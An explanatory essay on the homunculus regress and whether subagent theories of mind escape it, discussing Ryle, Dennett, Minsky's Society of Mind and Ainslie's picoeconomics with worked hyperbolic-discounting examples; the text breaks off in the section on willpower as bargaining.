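# Whether explaining a mind by negotiating subagents escapes the homunculus regress

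## What the homunculus regress is

The homunculus regress is an objection to theories that explain what a mind can do by placing a smaller mind inside it. "Homunculus" is Latin for "little man". The word was used earlier in embryology, where, according to Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, thinkers in the Aristotelian tradition held that an embryo already contains the adult in miniature. In the philosophy of mind, a homunculus is a part of the mind that a theorist posits to explain an ability, but that already has that ability itself. The theorist must then explain how the part has the ability, and if each explanation posits another such part, the regress never ends.

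Much of psychology runs this risk, because dividing the mind into parts is an old and useful way to explain it. People say that part of them wants to leave and part wants to stay, and Plato built a theory of the soul on such cases. Economists, therapists and decision theorists have since built theories in which the parts of a mind want things, compete and bargain. A part that can bargain looks much like a small person. Whether that ruins the explanation depends on what the part can do and what the theorist wanted to explain.

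### The inner viewer

Sight is the standard example. Light forms an image on the retina, the optic nerve carries signals from it to the visual cortex, and the cortex passes its results to the rest of the brain, which "sees" them. In *Homunculus Fallacy*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, abramdemski places the mistake in that final step. The earlier steps are real physiology, but the last one explains how a person sees by placing a second viewer inside the person. That inner viewer's sight needs explaining too. If the only available model of seeing is this one, the inner viewer has its own equivalent of a retina and a nerve, with another viewer at the far end. In an interview quoted in Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett pictures a little man with full human vision watching a little screen, who needs a smaller man in his own head watching a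 smaller screen.

The regress assumes both that seeing anything consists in viewing an inner picture of it and that viewing the picture is itself a case of seeing. Rejecting either assumption stops it. Anthony Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, does not object to images in the brain if these are patterns that a neurophysiologist can map onto features of the scene, only to the further claim that the mind perceives them. He recalls that Descartes warned his readers against imagining a second pair of eyes inside the brain to look at the retinal image, but then had the soul meet an image in the pineal gland, a small organ deep in the brain. This seems illuminating only because everyone knows what it is for a person to look at a picture, but that is what needs explaining, and in Kenny's words it "turns up grinning and unexplained in the shape of the manikin".

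In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued against stopping the series by making the inner viewer a special case. He was examining a theory on which a spectator at a horse race strictly observes only a private patchwork of colours, and having a visual sensation just is observing such a patchwork. Ryle objected that nobody observes anything without having at least one sensation, so observing the patchwork requires another sensation, and hence another patchwork. A defender can insist that inner observing, unlike the ordinary kind, requires no sensation, but Ryle answered that this explains sensations by means of an observer who has none. He compared treating sensation as a kind of observation to supposing that, because clothes consist of stitches, each stitch is a tiny garment.

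### The inner chooser

The same thing happens with choice. A person looks at a bag of crisps and a carrot, wants both, and eats the carrot. If we explain this by an inner chooser who weighs the two desires and picks one, the chooser is doing what the person did. To pick the carrot, it has to care more about health than about salt. So it has its own desires about which desires to heed, and something has to weigh those.

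Ryle gave the argument its classic form. His target was what he called the intellectualist legend, on which people act intelligently only by first considering a suitable rule and then applying it. But people can consider rules well or badly. On this view, a hero about to swim out to a drowning man must first call to mind a suitable moral maxim, rather than a cooking recipe or one of the thousands of other maxims he might think of, and picking the right one takes intelligence. If all intelligence comes from a prior act of intelligent reflection, he must first reflect on how to reflect, and so on without end, so he can never act. Ryle applied the same argument to the idea that pulling a trigger is voluntary because an inner act of willing caused it. If the willing was not voluntary, it is odd to call the pull voluntary. If it was voluntary, it needs an earlier act of willing to cause it, and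 the same problem arises again.

The regress argument proves only that intelligent acts cannot all owe their intelligence to earlier intelligent acts. Ryle went further, concluding that intelligence lies in how an act is done and that the search for hidden inner causes misconceives the question. Jerry Fodor, who defended computational explanations of thought, admitted that he would be "in trouble" if mechanistic answers were out of place here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, he put much effort into a reply, which the philosopher Julia Tanney judges a failure. The regress can be avoided without settling that dispute, because the earlier process may be *less* intelligent than the act it explains.

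Psychologists who study self-control have also faced the problem of an inner chooser. Early models relied on a single "executive" that intervenes when lower systems need correcting. Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, object that such a model identifies what the executive controls without explaining how. They also criticize later models that split the executive into functions such as "response inhibition" and "updating", because these labels only restate the task to be explained. Their own model of a person choosing between crisps and a carrot has no inner chooser. Perceptual evidence for each item builds up until it passes a threshold and the person notices the item. Support for "eat the crisps" and "eat the carrot" then builds up in separate counters, and the first counter to reach its threshold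 determines the action, without anything inspecting the counters and picking. If she eats the carrot, the race alone doesn't explain why support for it grew faster, which is a large part of what we want to know about her desires.

The homunculus charge is also easy to overuse. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited*, a 2026 paper on the control of movement, makes it against theories that posit an internal "planner" to compute the best path for a limb. The charge is fair if the planner is only a label. But engineers write programs that compute such paths, and every step of those programs is mechanical. A theory that spells out the steps has no homunculus, whatever the module is called.

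The phrase "homunculus fallacy" comes from a paper Kenny published in 1971, where it had a somewhat different sense. Kenny argued that verbs like "see" and "decide" belong to whole human beings and to things that behave like them, and that scientists go wrong when they apply such verbs to brains. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, credit him as a forerunner of their own objection to giving a part of an animal attributes that fit only the whole. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, separates this misuse of words from the regress, which is a failure to explain, and from the idea of an inner spectator for whom the brain stages a show, which implies a mind distinct from the body. Someone who writes that the brain "decides" and then gives the full mechanism misuses the verb by Kenny's standard but does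 not create a regress.

### When a regress is vicious

An endless series is not a fault in itself. Every natural number has a successor, and few people find this worrying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* contrasts this with a case in which Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on for ever. Anne now has a bag of sugar that came from nowhere, and nobody is a bag short.

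The encyclopedia reports the philosopher Ricki Bliss's view that the difference between the two cases depends on the question being asked. If the question is why a particular woman exists, the answer is that her parents did, and the same kind of answer works for each person in the line. But the line can't explain how anything comes to exist at all, since every link in it assumes something that exists. Another philosopher, Bob Hale, offers a test, which is whether the item that does the explaining does so *because* it has the property in question. If it does, its having that property needs explaining too, and so on down the line. An inner viewer explains sight only because the viewer sees, so a chain of viewers could show who reports to whom inside the head but not how anything sees.

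Positing one homunculus and stopping there is no defence against the regress, because a single unexplained viewer leaves the whole of the original puzzle. An infinite series of homunculi raises further objections. It would have to fit inside a skull, and it may also be extravagant. Nolan (2001), in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, argues that some regresses are bad simply because they are extravagant, as a theory can be when it posits far more than it needs. These objections don't apply to a theorist who posits only one homunculus, and in practice nobody posits more than a few. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), which concerns how physical states come to represent anything, uses "regress" to mean a systematic deferral in which each explanation brings in a resource of the kind that needed explaining, without claiming that the series is literally infinite.

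### Agents, subagents and discharge

In these theories, an agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can usefully explain by what it wants and what it takes to be true. The idea owes much to Dennett's intentional stance. As Balderas Rosas describes it, the observer attributes beliefs and desires to a person, an animal or an artefact, assumes that it acts rationally on them, and predicts what it will do. A cat waiting at a mousehole is an agent in this sense, but a falling stone is not, because attributing a desire to reach the ground would not improve on a prediction made from gravity.

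A subagent is a part of an agent that a theorist treats as an agent in its own right. It is a homunculus only if it has the ability the theory is meant to explain. For example, a part that does nothing except want sugar is a homunculus in a theory of wanting, but not in a theory of how people recognise faces.

To discharge an intelligent part is to replace it, in the end, by parts that need no intelligence at all. Fodor described a homunculus as a temporary stand-in for a set of instructions, and this is the sense in which many philosophers tolerate them. Figdor lists three conditions that such philosophers usually set for an explanation by parts:

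- The abilities of the parts differ from the ability of the whole.
- They are simpler than it.
- The division continues, level by level, until no part is intelligent.

Requiring the parts to have a different ability from the whole rules out the inner viewer. Alone, this requirement would still allow an inner chemist to explain how someone cooks, but a chemist's skill is no easier to explain than a cook's, so the parts' abilities must also be simpler. Even many inner clerks with very easy jobs would leave unexplained how a clerk reads his instructions, so the theorist must keep breaking abilities down until no part has to read or understand anything. Figdor states these conditions in order to reject them, arguing that wholes and parts elsewhere in science often share an ability.

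### Explaining conflict and explaining agency

Theorists divide minds into subagents for two purposes. One is to explain why a mind is divided, wavers or defeats its own plans, which takes agency for granted. The other is to explain agency itself, or how anything comes to have goals and pursue them. The regress threatens only the second explanation, because it must not presuppose something that already has goals and pursues them.

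Plato's *Republic* is the oldest well-known case, and it divides the soul to explain conflict. As Singpurwalla explains in *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic*, Socrates starts from the principle that one thing cannot do or undergo opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing, at the same time. Yet a thirsty man longs to drink and also refuses to, and Leontius is angry and disgusted with himself for his strong desire to look at some executed corpses. Socrates concludes that the soul has several elements, which he identifies as reason, spirit (the source of anger and pride) and appetite. The argument establishes that the soul is complex, but it doesn't explain how any element comes to want something. It also doesn't require the elements to be agents, because the thirsty man's conflict makes sense on both of the readings that Price contrasts in *Are Plato's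 Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*: a strong one, on which the elements are homunculi, and a weak one, on which they are aspects of a single person that tend to come into conflict.

Suppose a theorist posits two people inside a dieter, one who wants cake and one who wants to lose weight. This explains why she reaches for the cake and then pulls back, as each of them prevails in turn. It also explains why she resolves at noon, with no cake in sight, to have fruit, but eats the cake at nine in the evening. Her regret afterwards is sincere because the inner person who regrets eating the cake is not the one who ate it. If the theorist can also say when each is likely to win, the account yields predictions.

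These claims have content, but they don't explain what it is for the cake-lover to want cake: how it tells cake from the other things on the trolley, what makes cake a goal for it, and how having that goal gets a hand to move. The theory can explain the dieter's wavering without answering those questions, but it doesn't explain wanting, because it only attributes to a subagent what the whole dieter could already do.

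Making the parts very simple raises the opposite worry. *The skill of self-control* quotes the philosopher Adina Roskies, who observes that if deciding is merely a competition between streams of sensory information, a decision can happen without control, and perhaps without a mind, and no self remains to govern. The paper replies that such competitions still belong to the agent, because a conflict between a temptation and the agent's commitment triggers them and they are sensitive to that commitment. This may well distinguish self-control from other competitions in the brain, but it assumes an agent who already has commitments, and the paper acknowledges that its account is so far incomplete. To explain agency, one has to build it from parts that lack it and show that the result is still recognisably someone who decides.

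The main theories of inner parts differ in how much they try to explain. Dennett and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky try to explain agency itself by dividing the mind into ever simpler parts until only mechanism remains. The psychiatrist George Ainslie's picoeconomics treats a person as a market of competing interests, where an interest is a set of behaviours that one kind of reward selects over one range of delays. Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, addresses the parts as persons with feelings, beliefs and protective jobs, and looks for leadership to a calm centre that its therapists call the Self. Some decision theorists represent an agent whose preferences leave certain options unranked as a committee of subagents, each of which can veto a change. The most ambitious proposals seek a single set of laws for agents, their subagents and the groups they form.

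## Dividing a mind into ever simpler parts: Dennett and Minsky

The classic reply to the regress is to divide each inner agent into less capable ones, and to keep dividing until a machine could do the work of those that remain. This view is called homuncular functionalism, a name that Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, credit to the philosopher William Lycan. Functionalists hold that something is a memory or a desire because of the job it does, whatever it is made of.

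### A series that ends

The psychologist Fred Attneave set out the idea in "In Defense of Homunculi" (1961). He wrote that a regress threatens "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything" (quoted in Nizami 2017, *Reductionism ad absurdum*). If the eye and the optic nerve first pick out the edges in a scene, an inner agent has less to do than the whole person, and a smaller agent inside it can have even less to do. Attneave allowed a series of nested homunculi, as long as each performs some function that the next one in does not. He also thought that for every kind of behaviour, at least one neuron "decides" whether to start it, based on the activity of receptors and other neurons.

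Nizami objects that nesting the controllers undoes the idea of control. If each homunculus leaves part of its work to the one inside it, each controls only a single function, and none of them is *the* controller. But Attneave didn't need a single controller. If every level does one job and passes on the rest, the jobs run out, which is what he wanted. Nizami's stronger objection is that Attneave simply assumes the series isn't infinite. Attneave described how a series of homunculi could end, but he didn't show that the series for any actual ability does.

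Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, gives a tongue-in-cheek account of how a homunculus could explain shoe-tying. A little man in the head keeps a library. When a person intends to tie her shoes, he takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes*, reads that the left free end of the lace goes in the left hand, and presses a button labelled with those words. Cogs and levers then move the hand. If grasping a lace is too complicated for one button, he can call a shop foreman, whose workers search the incoming signals for traces of shoelace and flex the fingers.

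A man who can read a manual and act on it already has much of what we wanted to explain. Fodor replied that the explanation lies in the instructions, which break the skill into steps, and that the little man stands in only "pro tem" for whatever faculties apply them. He admitted he knew of no correct theory of those faculties. So the story explains the order of a person's movements but not how anything in her follows an instruction. One way to remove the reader is to build the rule into the mechanism. Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, points out that a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the bird represents them, and he thinks rules of thought can work the same way.

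Dennett had described the full descent in a 1975 essay, which he reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978) and later quoted in *Competition in the brain* (2008). He based it on how AI programmers work. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the computer into subsystems that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. Dennett called these "homunculi with a vengeance". The programmer then divides each of them into smaller and, more importantly, less clever ones. At the bottom are adders and subtractors, which a machine can replace because they need only enough intelligence "to pick the larger of two numbers when directed to".

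Suppose the evaluator's job is to choose the best of several answers. As a single part it is a homunculus, because choosing the best answer requires understanding the question. So the programmer replaces it with a part that counts the words each answer shares with the question, a part that checks whether the answer to a "who" question contains a person's name, an adder that totals the points, and a picker that takes the highest total. The adder and the picker are mindless, but the name-checker still has to recognize names, so the programmer must divide it further. If the finished program picks bad answers, its parts may be simple enough, but together they lack the ability the division was supposed to explain.

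Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, argues that an intelligent part can explain what a particular person does, but not what a mental capacity is. He imagines surgeons finding intelligent little men in someone's head, wired up to his senses and muscles. The little men would explain how he avoids walking into walls, and might even explain why he sees the page in front of him. They wouldn't explain what seeing is, since they see too. Similarly, if an animal digests its food only because a parasite in its gut does so, the parasite explains how that animal manages to digest, but not what digestion is. A theorist who only wants to know why one person did one thing can therefore stop at a clever part. Dennett had to keep dividing the mind into simpler parts because he wanted to know what understanding is.

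### Minsky's tower builder

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) divides the mind of a child stacking blocks into ever simpler parts, which he calls "agents". He uses the word in a weak sense, for any process simple enough to understand, whether or not it wants or believes anything. His rule is to check at every step that no agent is itself intelligent. Otherwise the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside.

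The agent for making towers is Builder, and the agents under it form a small tree:

- Builder switches on Begin, which chooses a place for the tower, Add, which adds a block, and End, which decides whether the tower is high enough.
- Add switches on Find, Get and Put.
- Find relies on See, Get on Move and Grasp, and Put on Move and Release.

Below these come many more, down to the agents that work the muscles of the arm and hand.

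At the top of the tree, the ability to be explained is tower-building, which Builder itself lacks. It doesn't plan, assign jobs or handle accidents. It runs through fixed steps until End detects that the tower is done. The agents build a tower because of the order in which they run, since Begin has to run once and Add has to repeat until End stops it. With the same agents in another order, a child might start tower after tower and finish none. The organisation therefore explains why there is a tower at the end, provided that Begin, Add and End can do their jobs. End's job may be very simple. If it compares the tower's height with a stored number, it is one of Dennett's parts that only pick the larger of two numbers.

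To add a block, Find must locate one, Get must fetch it, and Put must place it on top, so each has to pass something on to the next. Minsky stresses these connections because a list of the agents alone wouldn't let anyone predict what Builder does, just as knowing what each person in a town can do wouldn't reveal how the town runs. But the connections don't explain how Find avoids choosing a block that is already holding up the tower. Minsky writes that Find would need some understanding of how the blocks in view bear on its task, which calls for a theory of understanding and of how a machine could have a goal. At this level, then, Find is still a homunculus. In a toy world, a record of the blocks already used would be enough to remove the need for that understanding. Minsky says no one knows exactly how people avoid choosing such a block.

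See has a harder job still. It must recognise blocks of any colour and size, in any light, even when they are half hidden behind others, which is much of what the inner viewer was supposed to do. Minsky could point to a machine that he, Seymour Papert and their students built at MIT in the late 1960s. They connected a computer to a television camera and a mechanical hand with touch sensors in its fingertips, and wrote programs to find the edges of blocks. When those programs didn't work well, they added others that used the fingers to confirm what the camera had found. Other programs steered the hand around obstacles and checked after each step that the planned move had happened. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs.

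The robot proves that stacking blocks doesn't require a little builder inside the builder, though children may do it differently. The project left Minsky wondering whether even a thousand such skills would enable a child to fill a pail with sand.

Minsky's agents don't form a strict hierarchy either. To tell whether a scene contains two blocks or three, See may need Move to shift the front block aside, and Move needs See to detect obstacles, so each is working for the other at the same time. Minsky therefore gives such agents a temporary memory, which lets them put one job aside, do another and come back. This memory is a mechanism and doesn't introduce a homunculus.

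No single agent knows how to build. Minsky writes that Builder seems to know its job when seen from the outside, but from the inside it is only a few switches that turn each other on and off. He calls it an "agent" when he means the switches and an "agency" when he means everything they accomplish together.

### When Builder and Wrecker disagree

Minsky's child also likes knocking towers down, which is the job of an agent called Wrecker. When there is nothing to smash, Wrecker can switch on Builder to make a tower. The two agents conflict when the tower is high enough for Wrecker but not for Builder. The child can't both smash the tower and add to it, so it is natural to think that someone inside must decide which to do.

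Minsky puts a rule there instead. Builder and Wrecker both work under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All three come under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. By his principle of noncompromise, the longer the agents under a superior stay in conflict, the weaker that superior becomes against its own rivals. So if Builder and Wrecker are deadlocked, Play-with-Blocks weakens and the child may turn to her dolls. If the conflict goes on, Play weakens too, and Eat or Sleep takes over. Hunger and tiredness grow with waiting, so one of them must eventually win. An agent can stay active after losing control, though. A child on her way to bed may give the tower a last kick, because Wrecker is now free of Play's restraint and needs only a moment. She may also go on building in her head after she lies down.

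None of this requires an agent that understands the dispute. In cross-exclusion, which the book's *Glossary and Bibliography* describes, each of several agents inhibits all the others, and this is enough to ensure that only one stays active at a time. The account also has a testable consequence, that a child who is stuck on her tower should be easier to distract than an equally hungry child whose tower is going well. Minsky's only support for this is the common experience that small distractions are easy to resist until the work starts to go badly.

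The rule ends the deadlock, and the child goes off to have lunch without any part of her having worked out whether the tower should be taller. Many inner conflicts may well end like that, but people also strike deals with themselves. Minsky thinks his smallest agents know too little to negotiate, though he allows that in a real child the agencies for building and wrecking might become versatile enough to bargain, so that Wrecker waits for one more block in return for a louder crash. Each bargainer would have to represent what the other wants, foresee the crash and keep to the deal, and each of these abilities would have to be divided into simpler parts, as Find and See do. Minsky's theory therefore can't start from bargaining, because the division into parts has to explain it.

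Minsky does describe a cruder way for one part to influence another. Bored and sleepy while working on a problem, he imagined that a rival, whom he calls Professor Challenger, was about to solve it. The angry wish to beat Challenger, who in fact had no interest in the problem, kept Minsky working for a while. In his analysis, an agency called Work used Anger to hold off Sleep. Work only had to call up a thought that sets Anger off, without understanding Anger or offering it anything in return. He suggests that evolution removed the more direct connections because they were dangerous. If Work could simply turn off Sleep, people would soon wear their bodies out.

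### Dennett's competing neurons

Dennett came to doubt that the mind is as orderly as his own account implied. In 1989 he still defended what he called the pyramid of homunculi, but he agreed with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that a system designed entirely from the top down is too efficient to be biological. Such a system has no idle parts or wasted work, and designing it takes detailed foresight of the tasks it will meet. Natural selection has no foresight and uses whatever is available. Dennett found a suggestive case in artificial neural networks. A network can still tell dogs from cats almost as well after someone disables a node that is active whenever the subject is dogs, even though that node seems to be the part that recognises dogs. The network stops working if someone instead disables the nodes that seem to mean nothing.

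By 2008 Dennett had concluded that he had stopped the finite regress of homunculi "at least one step too early". He had expected neurons to be the obedient clerks at the bottom. In a computer, every circuit gets electricity whether or not it is useful. A neuron, he now thought, must compete with others for energy and raw materials, and it does so by gaining influence in its networks. This makes it an agent only in the sense that a yeast cell is one, and Dennett rejected the idea that individual neurons are conscious.

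Dennett still held this view in a 2013 talk, *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, where he defended the idea that the brain is a computer, but one very unlike a laptop. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), in a passage that Gessell and De Brigard quote, he located the truly mindless parts inside the neuron, so the regress is still finite but ends one level lower. These parts are among the neuron's motor proteins and microtubules, which he compared to the marching broomsticks in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*.

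The change also bears on what it takes to care about something. Dennett suggests that people doubt whether a computer could care because nothing inside it is ever at risk. If neurons do have something to lose, caring might begin with them. This conjecture about where caring comes from doesn't explain how a cell's need for energy could lead to something as different as a person's wish to finish a book. Dennett proposes that competition among neurons underlies the opposing pulls of emotion, but he doesn't trace any particular wish back to it.

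Gessell and De Brigard, two of Dennett's former students, argue that his revision has worse consequences for his theory than he recognised. They agree that neurons aren't simple switches. Neurons pass signals through direct junctions as well as across synapses, release chemicals that influence whole circuits, and seem to carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time. But Dennett's original plan was to divide the person into ever simpler parts, down to neurons that nobody had to describe in terms of wants and beliefs. If neurons have aims, a scientist who starts with them and works upwards may arrive at parts that don't match the ones she would reach by working down from the person. Suppose that the best description of some network is that it predicts whether a certain property is present. A psychologist who divides memory into encoders and retrievers may have no place for that property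 in her scheme. Such a mismatch would matter well beyond Dennett's theory, because many neuroscientists design their experiments to find the encoders and retrievers in the brain.

This objection doesn't bring the regress back, because a neuron can compete for energy without understanding English, and proteins can explain how it competes. The objection does cast doubt on whether the explanations from above and below ever meet. If they don't, Dennett has described how some machine could understand a question, but not how a person does. Gessell and De Brigard raise this possibility without giving a case in which it has happened. The network that tells dogs from cats comes close, since the job doesn't belong to the one node that seemed to have it. An engineer could still explain that network by calculating what its nodes do together, but her explanation would no longer describe a committee whose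 members have named jobs.

### Whether mindless parts can add up to a mind

Nizami thinks Attneave and Dennett were bound to fail because they tried to reduce intentionality to something that has none. Intentionality is the way a thought or a want is about something, as a wish for cake is about cake. He observes that adding circuits to circuits only produces larger and more complicated circuits.

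Minsky had already written a parody of this kind of argument. In the parody, no box can hold a mouse, because a box is only six boards and no single board can contain a mouse, which can just walk away from it. The reasoning fails because each board blocks one direction, and together they block them all. A whole can therefore have an ability that its parts lack entirely. Nizami would presumably have to accept this, since he favours the view that minds "emerge", and a mind that emerges from neurons also has parts without minds.

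But the box is convincing because anyone can see how six blocked directions leave no way out. Minsky conceded that too little was known about how mental agents interact to give a similar account of the mind. He did give a partial account of wanting. His *Glossary and Bibliography* defines a goal as a description of a final state, held inside a "difference-engine". This is a mechanism whose actions tend to make the present state more like the description. Such a mechanism can build a tower of six blocks by comparing the tower with the description, adding a block and comparing again. The definition appealed to Minsky because nothing inside the mechanism has to want the tower.

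The definition explains how having a goal can make a hand move. It doesn't explain what makes the stored pattern a description of a tower rather than of something else, or why the system has this goal rather than another. Programmers settled both questions for the robot at MIT, but a child has no programmer to settle them.

The reply therefore still depends partly on explanations that no one has given. To explain a particular ability, a theorist has to specify the parts, down to the simplest, and how they connect, then show with a working model or a derivation that they produce the ability without help from anyone who already has it. Building the robot did this for stacking blocks. To explain how the child does it, the theorist also needs evidence that her brain divides the work in the same way, because there may be many ways to stack blocks. A theory of wanting also has to explain where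 goals come from when no designer has chosen them. Learning is an obvious candidate, since a reward can strengthen a behaviour without anything inside the learner judging that the behaviour deserves it.

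## Picoeconomics: a person as a market of competing interests

Picoeconomics, short for micro-micro-economics, traces inner conflict to the way rewards lose value when people have to wait for them. George Ainslie developed the theory from experiments on pigeons, rats and people. In his market, possible behaviours compete, and the one with the highest expected reward at that moment wins. By reward he means only whatever makes the behaviour it follows more likely to happen again, so the competition doesn't require anything that understands the options. But Ainslie also describes interests that bargain with each other, keep truces and look for loopholes, which sound like things people do.

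### How delay changes preferences

Most economists assume that a reward loses a constant proportion of its remaining value for each day of delay. This is exponential discounting, and it keeps preferences stable. If someone prefers the larger of two rewards when both are a month away, she will still prefer it when both are close, unless she learns something new about them. People often don't behave this way. They plan an early night, stay up, and regret it in the morning.

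Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, traces such reversals to a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls roughly in inverse proportion to delay. He uses a formula from the psychologist James Mazur:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the reward's present value, A is its value if it came immediately, D is the delay, and k measures the person's impatience.

Suppose k is 1 per day, and a person can have either 60 units of reward or, by waiting one day longer, 100. Five days before the smaller reward is due, it is worth 60/6, or 10, and the larger one is worth 100/7, or about 14.3, so she plans to wait. When the smaller reward becomes available, it is worth the full 60, but the larger one is worth only 100/2, or 50, so she takes the smaller. Her preference switches half a day before the smaller reward is due, when each is worth 40, even though neither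 reward has changed and she has learned nothing new about them.

Her preference reverses because an extra day matters more when the wait is short. Going from no delay to one day halves a reward's value, while going from five days to six reduces it by only a seventh. An exponential discounter who values a reward half as much for each day of delay also prefers 60 now to 100 tomorrow, because the 100 is worth only 50 to her now. But she has the same preference five days in advance, when the two rewards are worth about 1.9 and 1.6 to her, so she never plans to wait and has no plan to break.

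Many people's stated preferences reverse when both rewards are delayed further. Reviewing Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures (2002) quotes an example in which Ainslie asks a roomful of people to choose between a $100 cheque they can cash immediately and a $200 cheque they can't cash for three years. More than half usually say they would take the $100. When he offers $100 in six years or $200 in nine, nearly everyone picks the $200.

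People who answer questions about imaginary cheques may say what they think is sensible or what they think the questioner wants to hear, a problem that experiments with animals avoid. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) gave six hungry pigeons 40 to 45 trials a day, in which the larger amount of food came four seconds after the smaller. Each trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so it couldn't get extra meals by choosing the earlier food. The pigeons chose the smaller amount when it was immediate, and shifted to the larger as the delay before the smaller one rose towards 12 seconds. Rats behaved similarly in an experiment whose abstract the website Behaviorist Book Club reproduces. They chose between a smaller, immediate reward and a larger, delayed one, with food in one phase and water in another. When the experimenters added the same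 extra delay to both options and raised it from 0 to 25 seconds, every rat switched to the larger reward, except for one rat in the water phase.

Many economists prefer David Laibson's "quasi-hyperbolic" variant of the curve, in which value falls exponentially with delay and any reward that isn't immediate is discounted once more. The model predicts that people will give in when a reward is imminent, and its supporters often attribute this to aroused appetite. It doesn't predict that preferences will reverse when both rewards are at least a year away. Yet Ainslie cites experiments in which people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three often did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. He adds that appetite has little to do with ordinary procrastination.

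Scott-Kakures asks whether the hyperbolic curve explains why people give in to temptation or merely represents the fact that they do. On its own, the formula seems to be mostly a redescription. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, Ainslie (2006) suggests that we should expect this shape because people perceive changes in warmth, brightness and weight in proportion to the original intensity, and may perceive delay in the same way. The curve also has a consequence that isn't apparent from a single reversal.

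### Choosing a whole series at once

Suppose the same person faces the choice between 60 and 100 every five days, starting today, and has to settle the next five choices now, all in the same way. Each reward has the following value to her today:

| Occasion | Smaller reward (60) | Larger reward (100), one day later |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| In 5 days | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| In 10 days | 5.5 | 8.3 |
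| In 15 days | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| In 20 days | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Total (before rounding) | 82.1 | 83.0 |

The larger rewards are now worth slightly more in total. They are worth 10 less than the smaller rewards in today's choice and a few units more in each of the other four, and it takes all four gains to make up the loss. With only four choices in the series, the smaller rewards would still be ahead, by 79.2 to 78.5.

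Bundling does not change the exponential discounter's preference. Since rewards lose half their remaining value with each day of delay, a choice five days off counts for 1/32 as much as today's, and a choice ten days off for 1/1,024, whichever reward she takes. Adding the later choices therefore raises both totals by the same proportion. The total for the smaller rewards rises from 60 to about 61.9 and the total for the larger ones from 50 to about 51.6, so she still prefers the smaller rewards by a ratio of six to five.

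Ainslie describes an experiment in which Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the effect of bundling on undergraduates. They first used an auction to find the smallest immediate sums that the students preferred to a larger sum a week later. Some students then chose between the two sums once a week for five weeks. Others made a single choice that covered all five weeks, and a much higher proportion of them took the larger, later sums. The effect was even greater with slices of pizza instead of money.

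Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, ran a similar experiment on rats to rule out the possibility that choosing for five weeks at once merely reminds students to be sensible. Each press of a lever delivered the chosen amount of sugar water once in one condition and three times in a row in the other. The rats chose the larger, later amount more often when one press determined three deliveries.

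These results count against exponential discounting, but less clearly against Laibson's curve. Suppose any delay, however long, halves a reward's value. In a single choice, the smaller, immediate reward is still worth more than the larger, later one, by 60 to 50, but when five choices are bundled, the larger rewards are worth more, by 250 to 180. Ainslie accepts that bundling can work on such a curve if the person already discounts the distant future very little. He objects that this patience itself needs explaining, because people start life with steep curves and have to learn prudence. With steep curves, the two theories differ sharply. In his example, four rewards of 10 units come ten time units apart, and he adjusts both curves so that the first is worth 1 unit when it is ten time units away. The four together are then worth 2.15 on the hyperbola, but only 1.11 on the exponential curve.

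### Interests and how to count them

The competitors in this market are interests, each selected by one kind of reward over one range of delays. The prospect of being thin selects behaviours such as buying vegetables and avoiding the bakery, while the prospect of ice cream selects a trip to the freezer.

Ainslie counts two interests only when each has something to gain by forestalling the other. Without such a limit, a theory could give each of a person's thousands of desires its own interest, and it would explain very little. Staying on a diet and eating ice cream are two interests because the diet is worth more to the dieter in the morning and the ice cream is worth more in the evening. In the morning she can gain by keeping ice cream out of the house, and in the evening by finding some reason why the diet doesn't apply. Chocolate and vanilla are not two interests for someone who just wants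 a cone, because she picks whichever attracts her more and has no reason to take steps beforehand against the other. If she regularly planned to have vanilla, gave in to chocolate at the counter and regretted it, she would have a motive for such steps, and the two flavors would count as separate interests.

People do take such steps. Ainslie cites studies of shoppers who buy tempting goods in small packets, although large ones are cheaper, and of students who set themselves early deadlines for term papers. Animals can do this too. Pigeons will sometimes peck a key whose only effect is to prevent a later choice between a small immediate meal and a larger delayed one. Rats will commit in advance to a smaller, sooner shock so that they can't later put it off and get a larger one.

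When both meals are still some time away, the pigeon values the larger one more. Pecking this key leads to the larger meal, so the reward strengthens the peck as it would any other behaviour. The pigeon doesn't have to foresee its own weakness, and at this level one interest can forestall another without any part of the bird planning it.

### Willpower as a bargain with later selves

Nobody makes the dieter settle five evenings at once. She can always eat the ice cream tonight and resolve to be good from tomorrow. In the worked example, this plan is worth more to her than any other:

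- She gives in today and waits on the four later occasions: 93.0.
- She waits every time: 83.0.
- She gives in every time: 82.1.
- She waits today and gives in on the four later occasions: 72.1.

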